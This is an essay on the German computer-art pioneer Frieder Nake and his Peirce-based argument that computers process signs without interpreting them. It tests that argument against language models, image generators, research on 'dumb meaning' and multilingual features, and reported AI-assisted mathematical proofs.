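# Frieder Nake's critique of generative AI

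## Who Frieder Nake is and what he has said about AI

Frieder Nake (born 1938) is a German mathematician, computer scientist and artist. In 1965 he was among the first people to exhibit computer-generated drawings. He taught computer science at the University of Bremen from 1972 until January 2024. He thinks that human intelligence includes more than computation and that any creativity in a computer-generated picture belongs to people. He had been programming for almost sixty years when generative AI (models that learn from large collections of data to produce new text, images or sound) reached a wide public, but he has said little about it directly. Most of his comments on AI concern the neural networks of the late 2010s or computers in general.

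### Career

In 1963 Nake was a mathematics student who worked in the computing center of the University of Stuttgart. The director, Walter Knödel, told him that the center was buying a drawing machine and asked him to write the software for it. Nake told Mark Amerika in *An Interview with Frieder Nake* (2022) that he agreed immediately, with no idea how to do it. The machine was a Zuse Graphomat Z64, a flatbed plotter controlled by punched tape that moved a pen over paper. The center's computer came from a different maker, so no ready-made program existed to connect the two.

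Nake wrote his program before the plotter arrived, and he took the tapes to the Zuse works in Bad Hersfeld to test them. In DAM's *Think the Image, Don’t Make it!*, the transcript of a talk at a Berlin gallery, he recalls that the plotter stopped after five minutes on every attempt. He knew the code well enough to see which holes in the tape were wrong, so he picked up scraps of punched paper from the floor and glued them in, and the machine then drew. The Stuttgart computer had no operating system, and Nake programmed it in machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor executes directly. He told Peter Bauman (2024), in *Frieder Nake on “Machinic” Miracles*, that he planned on paper which storage cell would hold which command and worked at the machine from eight in the evening to eight in the morning.

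*An Interview with Frieder Nake* (Smith, 2019) lists three exhibitions of computer-generated drawings in 1965. Georg Nees, a mathematician at Siemens, showed about a dozen abstract designs in Stuttgart early in the year. A. Michael Noll of Bell Labs followed in New York in April. In November, Nake and Nees exhibited together at the Galerie Wendelin Niedlich, a Stuttgart gallery and bookshop. Visitors wanted to buy, and Nake priced each sheet by the minutes the plotter had needed to draw it, partly as a comment on the art market. The press was less friendly, and after he organized another show in Darmstadt in early 1966, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* pictured him sitting in a café while the computer next door made his images.

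The Stuttgart philosopher Max Bense gave this work its theory. His information aesthetics applied the engineer Claude Shannon's mathematical concept of information to art. In Shannon's concept, the information in a message depends on how improbable the message is. In a symposium talk that Smith cites, Nake connected Bense's taste for cool rationality with a wish to counter the raw emotional appeal that Hitler had used. Nake went to Bense's Monday lecture every semester, and he credits Bense with coining the term "generative aesthetics" at the opening of Nees's exhibition. Nake took his doctorate in probability theory in 1967 and used the field in his art. His programs used random numbers to vary a drawing, and he wrote his own random number generators, while his colleagues used standard ones.

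Nake stopped producing computer art in 1971 and published a note titled "There should be no computer art". According to ACM SIGGRAPH's *SIGGRAPH 2025 Distinguished Artist Award* (2025), his reasons were mainly political, as he did not see how he could contribute to this art while being an activist against capitalism. He began to publish on the subject again in the mid-1980s. He had returned from Canada in 1972 for a professorship at the University of Bremen, then a new reform university. The university's *His Last Lecture* (2024) describes him as a teacher who brought Marx and Hegel into computer science and avoided slides full of equations. He retired on 30 January 2024, at the end of his 103rd semester.

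### How language models and image generators work

Nake's own programs consist of rules that he wrote. For a 1965 series of bundles of straight lines, he divided the sheet into invisible fields. In each field, the program placed a short line at random, moved along it at random intervals and drew strokes up and down at changing angles. The details were random within limits that Nake set. Anyone who can read the code can tell which rule produced each stroke.

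A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. In *Neural Networks & Aesthetics*, Nake (2020) gave his students the option of programming a small network of this kind, with three layers between input and output and weights that the user entered by hand. A large language model has billions of weights, and an automatic procedure called training sets them.

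Developers first collect a vast body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of this text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token actually comes next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the probability was one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was one in a hundred, about 4.6. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the penalty, then shifts all the weights slightly that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards, developers train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a program can check, so that it follows requests instead of merely continuing a text.

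The model produces an answer one token at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token, a small routine picks one, usually with some element of chance, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the text until the answer is complete.

Image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney turn a written prompt into a picture. The usual method is diffusion. Developers collect many captioned pictures and add random noise to them, ranging from a little to so much that nothing recognizable remains. A network estimates the noise from the noisy picture and its caption, and training adjusts the network's weights until these estimates are good. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, while the prompt steers each estimate. Some newer generators instead build a picture token by token, much as a language model builds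 text.

People write a lot of code for these systems too, including the structure of the network, the training procedure, and the routine that picks the next token. But nobody writes the rule that connects the word "portrait" with a certain arrangement of colors. Training encodes that connection across the model's weights, and researchers who study a trained model can recover only part of it. Running the model is still entirely computation, so Nake's general claims about computers apply to it. His account of the programmer, who thinks through a class of images and writes down its rules, is much harder to apply.

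### Public statements on AI, 2019 to 2025

Nake first took up the new neural networks as a teacher, in a seminar at the University of the Arts in Bremen in the summer term of 2019. In its announcement, *Neural Networks & all that. The new Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he described convolutional neural networks as the big current hype. These networks pass small filters across an image to pick out local patterns. He asked the students whether they believed that machines can learn, and told them to think first about how they had learned to ride a bicycle or tie their shoelaces. He promised a "critical and skeptical" approach, but the course still included the mathematics, and its outline reserves five of eleven meetings for neural networks. The titles of the sessions on AI put "Intelligence" in quotation marks.

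The artist and technologist Glenn W. Smith interviewed Nake by email, and the interview appeared on 31 May 2019 in a journal issue on the machine as artist. Smith asked about neural networks, particularly a 2015 algorithm that could apply van Gogh's style to any photograph. Nake called such research fantastic work and a difficult technical exercise that has little to do with art. He said that the computer is not an artist and that the researchers and engineers deserve the admiration.

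He went further into image generation in July 2020, in a one-week workshop for about sixty participants at the University of Bremen. He wanted to confront what his announcement called the "newly ignited myth of Neural Networks" with rational thinking. The workshop started from *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the Paris group Obvious had produced with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Christie's had estimated it at $7,000 to $10,000 and sold it for $432,500. In the workshop outline, Nake explains that such a system extracts data from portraits in a learning phase and then uses them to control the pixels of a new picture.

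A GAN does this with two networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into a picture G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture is a real one from the training collection. The training objective is the average of log D(x) over real pictures x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones. Training adjusts D to maximize this sum and G to minimize it, so the generated pictures become harder to tell from the real ones. Obvious put the formula on the canvas in place of a signature. In his slides, Nake quotes a press text that concluded from the formula that the artist "was not human", and introduces the next quotation as "similarly great".

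For course credit, students could write an essay critically comparing what "learning" means in a neural network with human learning. The reading list included introductions to GANs and papers on the sign theory of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which underlies Nake's theory of the computer. Of all Nake's statements, these course documents come closest to discussing today's image generators, since a GAN also learns from existing pictures and produces new ones. But they are teaching plans and contain more questions than positions.

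The interview with Amerika, an artist who had known Nake for 25 years, followed on 8 August 2022. A boom in generative art, including sales at Sotheby's and Phillips, prompted the interview, which contains Nake's fullest remarks on intelligence. Amerika asked him to explain a sentence from an email, that AI is "a specific case of computability" while intelligence is more than that. Nake also denied that the computer has any creativity, in answer to a question about AARON, the painter Harold Cohen's drawing program. For most of its history, AARON worked from rules that Cohen had written. The interview took place almost four months before ChatGPT came out. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney already had users, but neither man mentions them.

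In July 2024 Nake opened the Generative Art Summit in Berlin, held in honor of Herbert W. Franke, another pioneer of computer art. His conversation with Bauman took place shortly before the summit and was published on 10 July. Bauman asked how the cybernetics of Nake's student years relates to present AI art built on neural networks. Nake answered with the history of the idea of generative rules, above all in Noam Chomsky's grammar, and did not discuss neural networks. Earlier in the conversation he had suggested that some breathtaking works in current gallery shows might be based on trivial software, but added that he was "not familiar with the current exciting technology" and that things might have changed. The remark concerns gallery art, but it is a reason to treat anything he said about AI that year with caution.

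Nake's written contribution to the meeting, in art meets science's *Generative Art Summit Berlin*, looks back to 1965 and describes how the computer moved artists away from their materials. It does not mention AI. *Review of The Generative Art Summit* (Mason, 2025) reports one sentence from his lecture: "art is always generative, or it is not at all."

The DAM talk took place on 12 September 2025, at the opening of an exhibition for the sixtieth anniversary of the first shows. Nake spoke mostly about his early drawings and a new software work, and did not refer to AI by name. He said he firmly believed that no machine would ever achieve anything comparable to human intuition, which he thinks is possible only in living organisms. He also urged the audience to stay critical of algorithms and to draw boundaries; his own is that students cannot reach him on a smartphone.

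There is no mention of ChatGPT, DALL-E or Midjourney in these interviews, texts and course papers, and no discussion of large language models. The most recent course on compart's *Frieder Nake*, his university website, dates from summer 2021. He may have commented on the newer systems elsewhere, for example in the German press or in the recorded Berlin lecture. Unless he has, readers have to infer his critique of chatbots and prompt-driven image generators from what he says about computers in general and about the neural networks he taught in 2019 and 2020.

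## Nake's argument that computers process signs without interpreting them

Nake bases his view of computers on Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, which he first encountered in Max Bense's lectures. He argues that a computer handles only the perceptible side of a sign and that people supply the meaning. He developed this argument in papers from 1996 to 2008, with conventional software in mind, and repeated the main claim in 2022.

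### Signs and the three reductions

Peirce defined a sign as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". A sign has three parts: a perceptible vehicle (the representamen), an object the vehicle stands for, and an interpretation it produces (the interpretant). Nake (2008), in *Surface, Interface, Subface*, gives the example of a red traffic light. The representamen is the light. The object is the meaning a whole culture shares, that drivers must stop. The interpretant is how a particular driver interprets the light at that moment, perhaps as "stop" or as "drive on very carefully". An interpretant is itself a sign and can produce further interpretants, so the chain has no natural end and stops because the driver has to act.

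The sign is therefore a relation between the three parts. A red lamp with nobody to read it is only a glowing object. Nake (2001), in *Das algorithmische Zeichen* ("The Algorithmic Sign"), adds that people make signs rather than find them ready-made in nature. The definition thus includes a human being, and much of the later argument depends on this.

In *Kunstliche Kunst* ("Artificial Art"), a panel statement on computers and aesthetics, Nake (1996) wrote that a computer can treat a real process only after three reductions: things become signs, signs become bare representamens, and representamens become computable structures. Nake and his Bremen colleague Susanne Grabowski returned to these reductions in *Human–computer interaction viewed as pseudo-communication* (2001), where they point out that nobody can put a physical thing into a computer, only something that stands for it.

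One of Nake's stories about the Stuttgart computing center illustrates the three reductions, although he tells it for a different purpose. In 1963 or 1964, a mechanical engineer wanted to calculate how a metal sheet vibrates, and a young mathematician at the center wrote the program for him.

The engineer carried out the semiotic reduction, from thing to sign. He described the sheet by a differential equation and conditions that fixed the solution's position and direction at both ends. This step discards the sheet itself and every property he chose to leave out.

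The syntactic reduction keeps the form of the description and drops what it refers to and what it suggests. The mathematician accepted the equation as his starting point and took little interest in the mechanics. The engineer was responsible for whether the equation described real metal. This step removes the link between the symbols and the metal sheet, along with the engineer's reason for caring about the answer. The calculation would have run the same way if the equation had described something else.

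The algorithmic reduction turns the remaining form into something a machine can execute, which takes more than formal notation. In an essay that shares its title with Nake's 2025 talk, Nake and Grabowski (2017) require an algorithmic description to be finite, unambiguous and effective. "Effective" means that every statement reduces to operations whose meaning is already known in every detail. The equation had no exact solution that the two men could write down, so the mathematician chose an approximation method. They guessed the missing starting values, let the computer calculate from the left end to the right, compared the result with the required end point, and adjusted the guess. This last reduction removes whatever a step-by-step procedure cannot capture. In this case, it replaced a continuous curve with a list of approximate numbers.

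Each attempt took up to five minutes. After two or three months, the engineer decided he had enough evidence for his theory of the sheet. In Nake's terms, the numbers regained meaning when the two men read them.

Although Nake sees the reductions as a loss, he wrote in the 1996 statement that they also open up a field for new algorithmic works, and his own drawings depend on them. He and Grabowski matched syntactics (the form of signs) with data, semantics (what signs mean) with information, and pragmatics (how people use signs) with knowledge. They argued that a computer has access only to form, so it manipulates data and never knowledge, and artificial intelligence is therefore "a non-issue". This classification settles what to call the machine's operations but does not show how much they can achieve, so it gives limited support for dismissing AI. In a footnote to the same passage, Nake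 and Grabowski grant that AI research often produced good software despite its advocates' exaggerated claims.

### The algorithmic sign

Computers nevertheless seem to work with meanings. Nake's explanation is that the stripped-down sign inside the machine is still a complete sign for the person at the screen. He called this an algorithmic sign, meaning one that a person interprets and a computer processes at the same time. He developed the idea in 2000 in discussions with the linguist Peter Bøgh Andersen at Aarhus University.

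Nake's example is the folder icon on a computer screen. The icon is a patch of light that stands for a directory, which is a list of files. To the user it may mean "everything I need for this essay". When the user clicks on it, the software finds the directory and displays the list without using that meaning.

The sign thus has two interpretants. Nake calls the user's the intentional interpretant and the computer's the causal interpretant. A person interprets by choosing a context and settling on one of many possible meanings. A computer can work only in the context of computability, where it carries out the one operation its program prescribes. Nake calls this "determination" and describes it as the limit case of interpretation, in which only one option remains. Even when a symbol has several functions in a program, fixed rules determine which one applies. In many programming languages,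 for example, a plus sign adds numbers but joins pieces of text.

Nake and Grabowski call the machine's half of the algorithmic sign a signal. In a signal, the object and the interpretant coincide, so people can't dispute its meaning as they can a sign's. A command stands for an operation, and the only interpretation it receives is that the machine performs the operation.

In the 2001 paper, Nake says he accepts the computer as a second interpreter "a little" against his own prejudices, and only in a very restricted sense. He also gives a stricter definition, under which interpreting means assigning a meaning that matters for action and belongs to the situation, context and interests of a living, bodily being. Under this definition, no machine can interpret anything, however well it performs, so the dispute is about whether to accept the definition. Nake and Grabowski accept it because people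 are living creatures with bodies and an innate interest in staying alive, while computers are things that people have built. A critic can reject the requirement of a living body, or accept it and look for a weaker kind of meaning that does not need a living interpreter.

Nake describes the same division in a digital object as one between surface and subface. In the simplest case, the surface is the picture on the screen, and the subface is the display buffer, the part of memory that holds that picture as numbers. The user looks at the surface while the program changes the subface, and the two match one to one. Nake says that the surface corresponds to the intentional interpretant and the subface to the causal one, but he does not treat them as identical, since both faces belong to the machine and the intentional interpretant arises in a person.

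Nake and Grabowski also apply the idea to one of Nake's early drawings, *Homage to Paul Klee* (1965), in *Zwei Weisen, das Computerbild zu betrachten* ("Two Ways of Looking at the Computer Image"). The work exists both as ink on paper and as a punched tape that encodes every movement of the pen. A person looking at the tape will not see the picture in it, while the drawing machine can execute the tape but can do nothing with the finished sheet. They write that, for the processor, interpretation is reduced to determination and meaning to calculation.

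### Pseudo-communication

Nake and Grabowski used the algorithmic sign to explain what happens when people appear to communicate with computers. They were arguing against the physical symbol system hypothesis of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which they understood as the claim that humans and computers are both information-processing systems. They thought the comparison ridiculous but wanted to know why intelligent people accepted it. They concluded that brains and computers both work on signs, and that computers do so with great success, so an observer who sees only this similarity can easily take the two for equals.

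Someone writing a letter on a computer tries to put a thought into words. The computer receives the typed characters as codes and transforms them as its program prescribes. When the result appears on the screen, the person immediately and involuntarily reads it as words. The words change from signs into signals and back into signs too quickly for anyone to notice.

Nake and Grabowski argue that nothing passes between the person and the computer. The person interprets in an open-ended way, the computer carries out fixed operations, and the keyboard and screen couple the two processes. They call the result pseudo-communication because it resembles communication from the outside but lacks essential features of it. People who speak of communicating with a computer are therefore, in their words, "right and wrong at the same time".

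They apply this to educational software. A designer can plan a surprise and be fairly sure that learners will be surprised, but cannot predict what they will learn from it. This is true, but it also holds for a human teacher or a novelist, so an audience's freedom to interpret does not separate computers from people. The difference has to be that a teacher means something by the surprise and the software does not.

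Nake summarized his argument in a 2022 interview with Amerika, who asked whether the computer is a semiotic machine, a machine for signs. Nake said he still likes the description, since data and programs hardly exist as material things and, like signs, stand for something else. But he said the computer must first reduce signs to their syntactics and can operate only on that level, not on their semantics or pragmatics, because it "has no capability of interpreting. Just zero." He found it a miracle that such operations still help people.

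In the same answer, Nake called the expression "semiotic engine" nice but false, though he had used it himself three years earlier, when he told Smith that the computer, "as the semiotic engine", is always good for a surprise. He did not explain why "engine" is false while "machine" is acceptable, and his objection that the computer handles only the form of signs applies equally to both. "Just zero" also sounds harsher than the "limit case" of 2001, but the position is much the same, because the earlier paper already denied that a machine interprets in the full sense.

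### A chatbot's reply in Nake's terms

The following example applies Nake's theory to chatbots, which he does not discuss in these writings. Suppose a user types "My dog died this morning" and the chatbot replies "I'm so sorry. Losing a companion like that is very hard."

The user carries out the semiotic reduction by putting the event into words. For the user, the sentence stands for the death of one particular dog and may evoke memories of twelve years of walks. None of those memories enters the machine unless the user types them.

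The syntactic reduction happens when software splits the sentence into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The number for "dog" only marks a position in that list, so the developers could have chosen a different number before training and the system would have worked equally well.

The trained model already provides the algorithmic reduction, because it turns the numbers that represent the text into probabilities for the next token. In human writing, condolences often follow news of a death, so the model gives tokens such as "sorry" a high probability after such news. Once the reply is complete, the software converts the numbers back into letters.

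The letters then appear on the surface, and the user reads them as sympathy. The user may feel comforted, or may be annoyed to receive condolences from a program. Either reaction is an interpretant, and on Nake's account the dog's death has meaning nowhere else in the exchange. Under his theory, the user's comfort can be real even though nothing in the machine was sorry.

Nake's analysis still holds when chance leads a chatbot to answer the same message differently on two occasions. He describes the computer's operation as precise and repeatable, and programs usually calculate their random numbers from a starting value, so the same starting value gives the same series. Nake's drawing programs also used random numbers, and he never took that as a sign that the computer was making choices.

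Context is harder to fit into Nake's argument. He says that people interpret by creating and selecting contexts, but a language model also treats "dog" differently in a message about a death and in one about a hot dog stand. Nake could reply that the weights fix how each context affects the output, making this a much larger version of the plus sign with two functions. That reply addresses how the model runs more than where its weights came from. Training extracted the pattern of offering condolences from the way people use words, and the literary scholar Hannes Bajohr argues that such patterns amount to a limited, "dumb" kind of meaning.

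### Hype and emergence

Nake's explanation of hype follows from the same theory. He told Amerika that the computer is marvelous but dangerous, because its work with signs always invites speculation about it. The mathematician Felix Hausdorff had called humans the semiotic animal. Nake said that this animal now lives constantly with the semiotic machine and tends to develop fantasies about it "that have no rational foundation whatsoever".

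The analysis of pseudo-communication offers a plausible explanation of why people are tempted to see a mind in a computer. People turn signals back into signs so quickly that they do not notice doing it, and they credit the machine with the meaning they added. A chatbot should provoke this more than a spreadsheet does, because people interact with it through ordinary conversation. The analysis cannot show that people are wrong to see a mind, because they would interpret the output in the same way if there were one behind it. The case against a mind has to come from the earlier argument about interpretation.

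In 2019 Nake also said that research on programs that imitate a painter's style is rewarding because the press will jump on it. In his view, the coverage restarts the public debate over whether the computer is an artist, which he called a "non-question".

Smith pressed him on this point by raising emergence, the ability of relatively simple systems to show sophisticated behavior, and asked whether what neural networks can do is not astounding. Nake agreed that it is, though he again credited the engineers. He denied that emergent behavior is ever totally new, saying it was "implicit in the model's computational implementation" from the beginning. He said that algorithms do things nobody could have predicted, but that people could in principle list everything a given algorithm does, though in practice they prefer to wait and see.

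Nake's claim is too strong for algorithms in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, so a complete list of behaviors is sometimes impossible in principle. Nake is right about a language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its texts, but the list would be too long to be useful. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 100 possible messages of just twenty tokens.

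An ability can also be "implicit" in a model's weights and still be new to everyone, including the engineers who trained it. Every theorem is implicit in the axioms from which it follows, yet mathematicians still count a proof as a discovery. Nake's remark does rule out the idea that something beyond the computation has entered the machine. But it fits less easily with his advice to admire the engineers, because much of what is implicit in a trained model comes from the people who wrote the texts or made the pictures in its training data.

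## Whether trained models carry meaning, and whether intelligence is more than computation

Nake developed his theory of signs for software whose rules a programmer had written. A trained model's patterns come from texts and pictures that people made, and Bajohr argues that these patterns retain some of their meaning. Nake separately claims that intelligence is more than computation. In October 2026, AI systems began to prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, which is a new kind of evidence bearing on that claim.

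### Bajohr's "dumb meaning"

In *Dumb Meaning*, Bajohr (2023) answers the view that computers process syntax and never semantics. Nake shares this view, though Bajohr does not mention him. Bajohr takes its classic statement from the cognitive psychologist Stevan Harnad, who described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. In this account, a symbol in a computer leads only to other symbols, much as a dictionary in an unknown language explains each word with more unknown words. Any meaning in the output is then "parasitic" on the people who read it.

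Bajohr accepts this for older programs such as ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA found the pattern "you … me" and copied the word in between into a stock reply: "What makes you think I hate you?" The program would have treated any other word there the same way.

A language model treats a word according to how people have used it. Training gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues found that differences between vectors also capture relations between words. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

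To see how this works, suppose each word has two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for gender, with king = (0.9, 0.8), man = (0.1, 0.8), woman = (0.1, 0.2) and queen = (0.9, 0.2). King minus man is (0.8, 0), which is the royalty without the gender. Adding woman gives (0.9, 0.2), the vector for queen. Real vectors have hundreds of unlabeled numbers, and the result is only close to the vector for queen. The usual test also excludes the three input words as answers, because the nearest vector is often "king" itself. The relation is looser than the equation suggests, but the model learned gender from the texts without anyone programming it in.

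Bajohr calls this a first degree of dumb meaning. It fits the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs. The meaning is "dumb" because it involves no mind and because the model relates words only to each other, not to the things they name. Bajohr still considers it more than something readers project onto the output, since the model brings out regularities that no single text states.

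He finds a second degree in DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. It relies on CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet. One network turns each caption into a vector t, and another turns each picture into a vector v of the same length. For a batch of n pairs, the training program fills an n-by-n table with the product t · v (the sum of the products of matching entries) for every caption and every picture. It then adjusts the weights so that the product is high for the true pairs, on the diagonal, and low for all the others. After training, CLIP can match a new photograph of a cat with the word "cat". DALL-E 2 uses this link from text to picture to steer a diffusion model toward a picture that fits the prompt.

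The pictures matter to Bajohr because a photograph is causally connected to its object, as when light from a cat falls on a camera's sensor. Peirce called a sign with such a connection an index, as smoke is an index of fire. Bajohr also cites a 2021 study of CLIP that found single units responding to both the picture of a thing and its written name. He grants that no such system learns what it means to share a world with a cat. But he objects to treating full human meaning as the only kind, because that leaves no way to describe how CLIP differs from ELIZA.

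Bajohr also concedes that this artificial meaning is "always also parasitic", because the training data come from people and people interpret the results. His disagreement with Nake is therefore fairly narrow, since he attributes most of the meaning to people and Nake attributes all of it to them.

### Whether correlations are still form

The best reply open to Nake is that a correlation between signs is a fact about their form. A program can count how often "king" appears near "throne" without any contact with kings. The arithmetic then works on numbers derived from such patterns, and only someone who knows what a queen is can see that the answer is right. The same is true of pictures, because CLIP receives a photograph of a cat as a grid of numbers and has no contact with the cat. The three reductions therefore apply to the photograph as they do to a word.

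Brödner gives fuller grounds for this reply in *›Informatik‹*, a 2022 essay on the foundations of computer science. He uses the same reading of Peirce, citing Nake and Grabowski. He argues that people ascribe meaning in a concrete situation in which they act, and that it is never a property of an object, so a repeatable machine operation can't contain it. He describes machine learning as function approximation, or fitting a general function to data, and says that even the goal comes from the developers.

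That is an accurate description of training, but it does not settle the dispute, because a fitted function can still track something real. "King" and "queen" appear in similar sentences because kings and queens do similar things, so the distribution of the words partly reflects what they mean. Nake could accept this and still deny that the model has meaning, on the grounds that it reproduces the pattern without interpreting it.

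Peirce supports Nake's argument less than Nake's use of him suggests. He wrote that a bullet hole is a sign of the shot whether or not anybody has the sense to connect the two. On that view, an index does not need a person to complete it, and the causal link between the cat and the photograph helps make the photograph a sign before anyone looks at it. Nake himself added the stricter requirement that only a living, bodily being can interpret.

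In *From grammar to text*, Valle (2025), a scholar of signs, points out that in ordinary programming a person supplies rules and data and the machine returns answers. In machine learning, the person supplies data and the desired answers, and the machine returns the rules. Valle connects this with what Peirce called abduction, the step from a puzzling fact to a rule that would explain it, and describes machine learning as a way to automate it. Brödner, however, lists abduction among the human abilities that go beyond machine calculation.

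Valle's comparison overstates what the machines do, because training searches among functions of a kind that the developers fixed in advance, while Peirce's reasoner can come up with an entirely new idea. Valle stresses that the programs run on standard, deterministic computers, so Nake's description of what happens inside them still holds. But the engineer in Nake's story of the vibrating metal sheet chose which properties to keep and which to drop, whereas nobody made that choice for the word "king".

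### Concepts shared across languages

Researchers can also look for traces of meaning more directly, by breaking a model's activity into "features", patterns that respond to a recognizable subject. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered one for largeness, and other features then produced the word in the language of the question. The researchers also replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in French and Chinese as well, which suggests that these features help to produce the answer. The swap worked only at about six times the normal strength, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

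A model trained mostly on English might translate everything into English first. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Their larger models had twelve layers and about 178 million weights. English made up 20 to 90 percent of the training text, depending on the model, and one extra model was trained only on equal amounts of the other four languages.

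For each feature, the researchers counted the text samples in each language that activated it and converted the counts into shares p. They then calculated the entropy, −Σ p log p, and scaled it to run from 0 for a feature that responds to one language to 1 for a feature that responds equally to all of them. The average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers five and six, so the shared features do not depend on English. Much smaller models with only four layers did not show the pattern.

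Harrasse and colleagues also switched off the late features of one language and added those of another. The right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, though getting it to first place usually took further adjustments. The models they trained are all tiny by commercial standards, but they found the same curve in a Llama model with a billion weights, and Anthropic found that sharing grows with model size.

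These results strengthen Bajohr's case. "Small" and the Chinese "小" have no letters or sounds in common, so a feature that responds to both must track something the words share in use, which most people would call semantic, rather than their shape. The interventions also show that such features affect what the model writes, which goes beyond the evidence Bajohr had.

Nothing has changed under Nake's definition. A feature is a number computed from other numbers, and a researcher named it "smallness" after looking at the texts that activate it. But if "form" includes every pattern that a computer can process, even the one shared by "small" and "小", then by definition computers process only form, and the claim does not identify anything a particular computer cannot do. Nake could still deny that the machine interprets, but only because he requires a living interpreter.

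### Mechanized mental labor

Nake told Amerika that the computer is a machine to mechanize mental labor, as earlier machines mechanized manual labor. Such a machine can carry out only what is computable. Nake counts computing as intelligent because people do it with their minds, but he considers the computable functions only a part of the intelligent ones. "Humans can carry out more", he said. If so, AI can never cover the whole of intelligence. He did not give an example of an intelligent function that is not computable.

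No computer can compute certain mathematical functions, such as the one in Turing's proof, which tells whether a given program will ever stop. But nobody has shown that people can compute it in every case either, so its existence does not support Nake's argument.

Brödner tries to fill this gap with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine can apply. For any such system F that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula G that in effect means "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove G, so G is true. Brödner concludes that the mathematician recognizes a truth that the system can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had used the theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar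 argument.

Most logicians reject this argument, largely because of an objection that Hilary Putnam raised in 1960. The mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this for a system complicated enough to match everything a human mathematician can do. Constructing G is also mechanical, and in 1986 Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a full proof of Gödel's theorem.

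The premise that humans exceed computation remains unproved. It might still be true, for instance if the brain depends on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce, as Penrose believes. But behavior alone could never establish it, because for any finite list of questions, some program could give the same answers as a human.

When Nake says intelligence is "more" than computation, he may instead mean that it includes understanding a problem, or caring how it turns out, and these are not functions from inputs to outputs. John Searle made the general point in 1980 that simulating something is not the same as producing it, and his example was that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. In that sense, intelligence would be more than computation even if a computer could match every answer a person gives.

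His comments on the brain fit this second meaning better. He told Amerika that he feels personally insulted and gets "mad and aggressive" when anyone connects the brain with the computer. He said the computer has nothing of life, while the brain is "only life" and dies with the body. This is a difference between them, but a living thing and a machine can still be alike in other ways. Surgeons, for example, implant pumps that do part of a living heart's work. Nake and Grabowski had themselves observed in 2001 that brains and computers both work on signs.

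His argument is stronger against the idea that neural networks copy the brain. Valle recalls the biologist Francis Crick's objection that the standard training method sends errors backward through the network, but nobody has seen nerve fibers carry information backward in this way. Valle prefers to picture a network as a series of geometric steps that smooth out a crumpled sheet of paper.

Nake's 2025 remark that no machine will match human intuition is also based on the difference between living things and machines. In the same talk, he illustrated what machines can do with an example from his student years, when he wrote programs for the engineers at Stuttgart. He told the DAM audience that a machine can't do anything by itself, then corrected himself, saying that it can show people their errors, but only because people have written programs that detect them.

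### The proofs of October and November 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by its AI that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. It gave the proof to a committee of outside experts, who withheld it from publication while they checked it. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a known estimate.

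Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. There is no paper to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers also accepted it.

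These proofs refute the view that machines cannot do mathematics at this level. Brödner had argued that machines are incapable of intuition and abduction, and his main example was a mathematical proof. He also thought that a method built for one well-defined task could be adapted to others only with great effort, but Torres notes that OpenAI published 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. In January 2025, Valle doubted that language models suit programming, because an algorithm must be correct and a model's output is only likely to be. Every line of Alpöge's proof also has to be correct. Valle was right that a model's output is not guaranteed to be correct, which is why the proof checkers mattered.

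Nake made no such prediction about mathematics, and his claim about computability still stands. A program that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually find a proof of any provable theorem, so finding a proof in a formal system was always a computable task. That method is far too slow to be useful, but the AI systems added a way to find proofs in months. Mathematical discovery is therefore no longer an obvious example of something beyond computation, though the proofs do not show that human intelligence is only computation.

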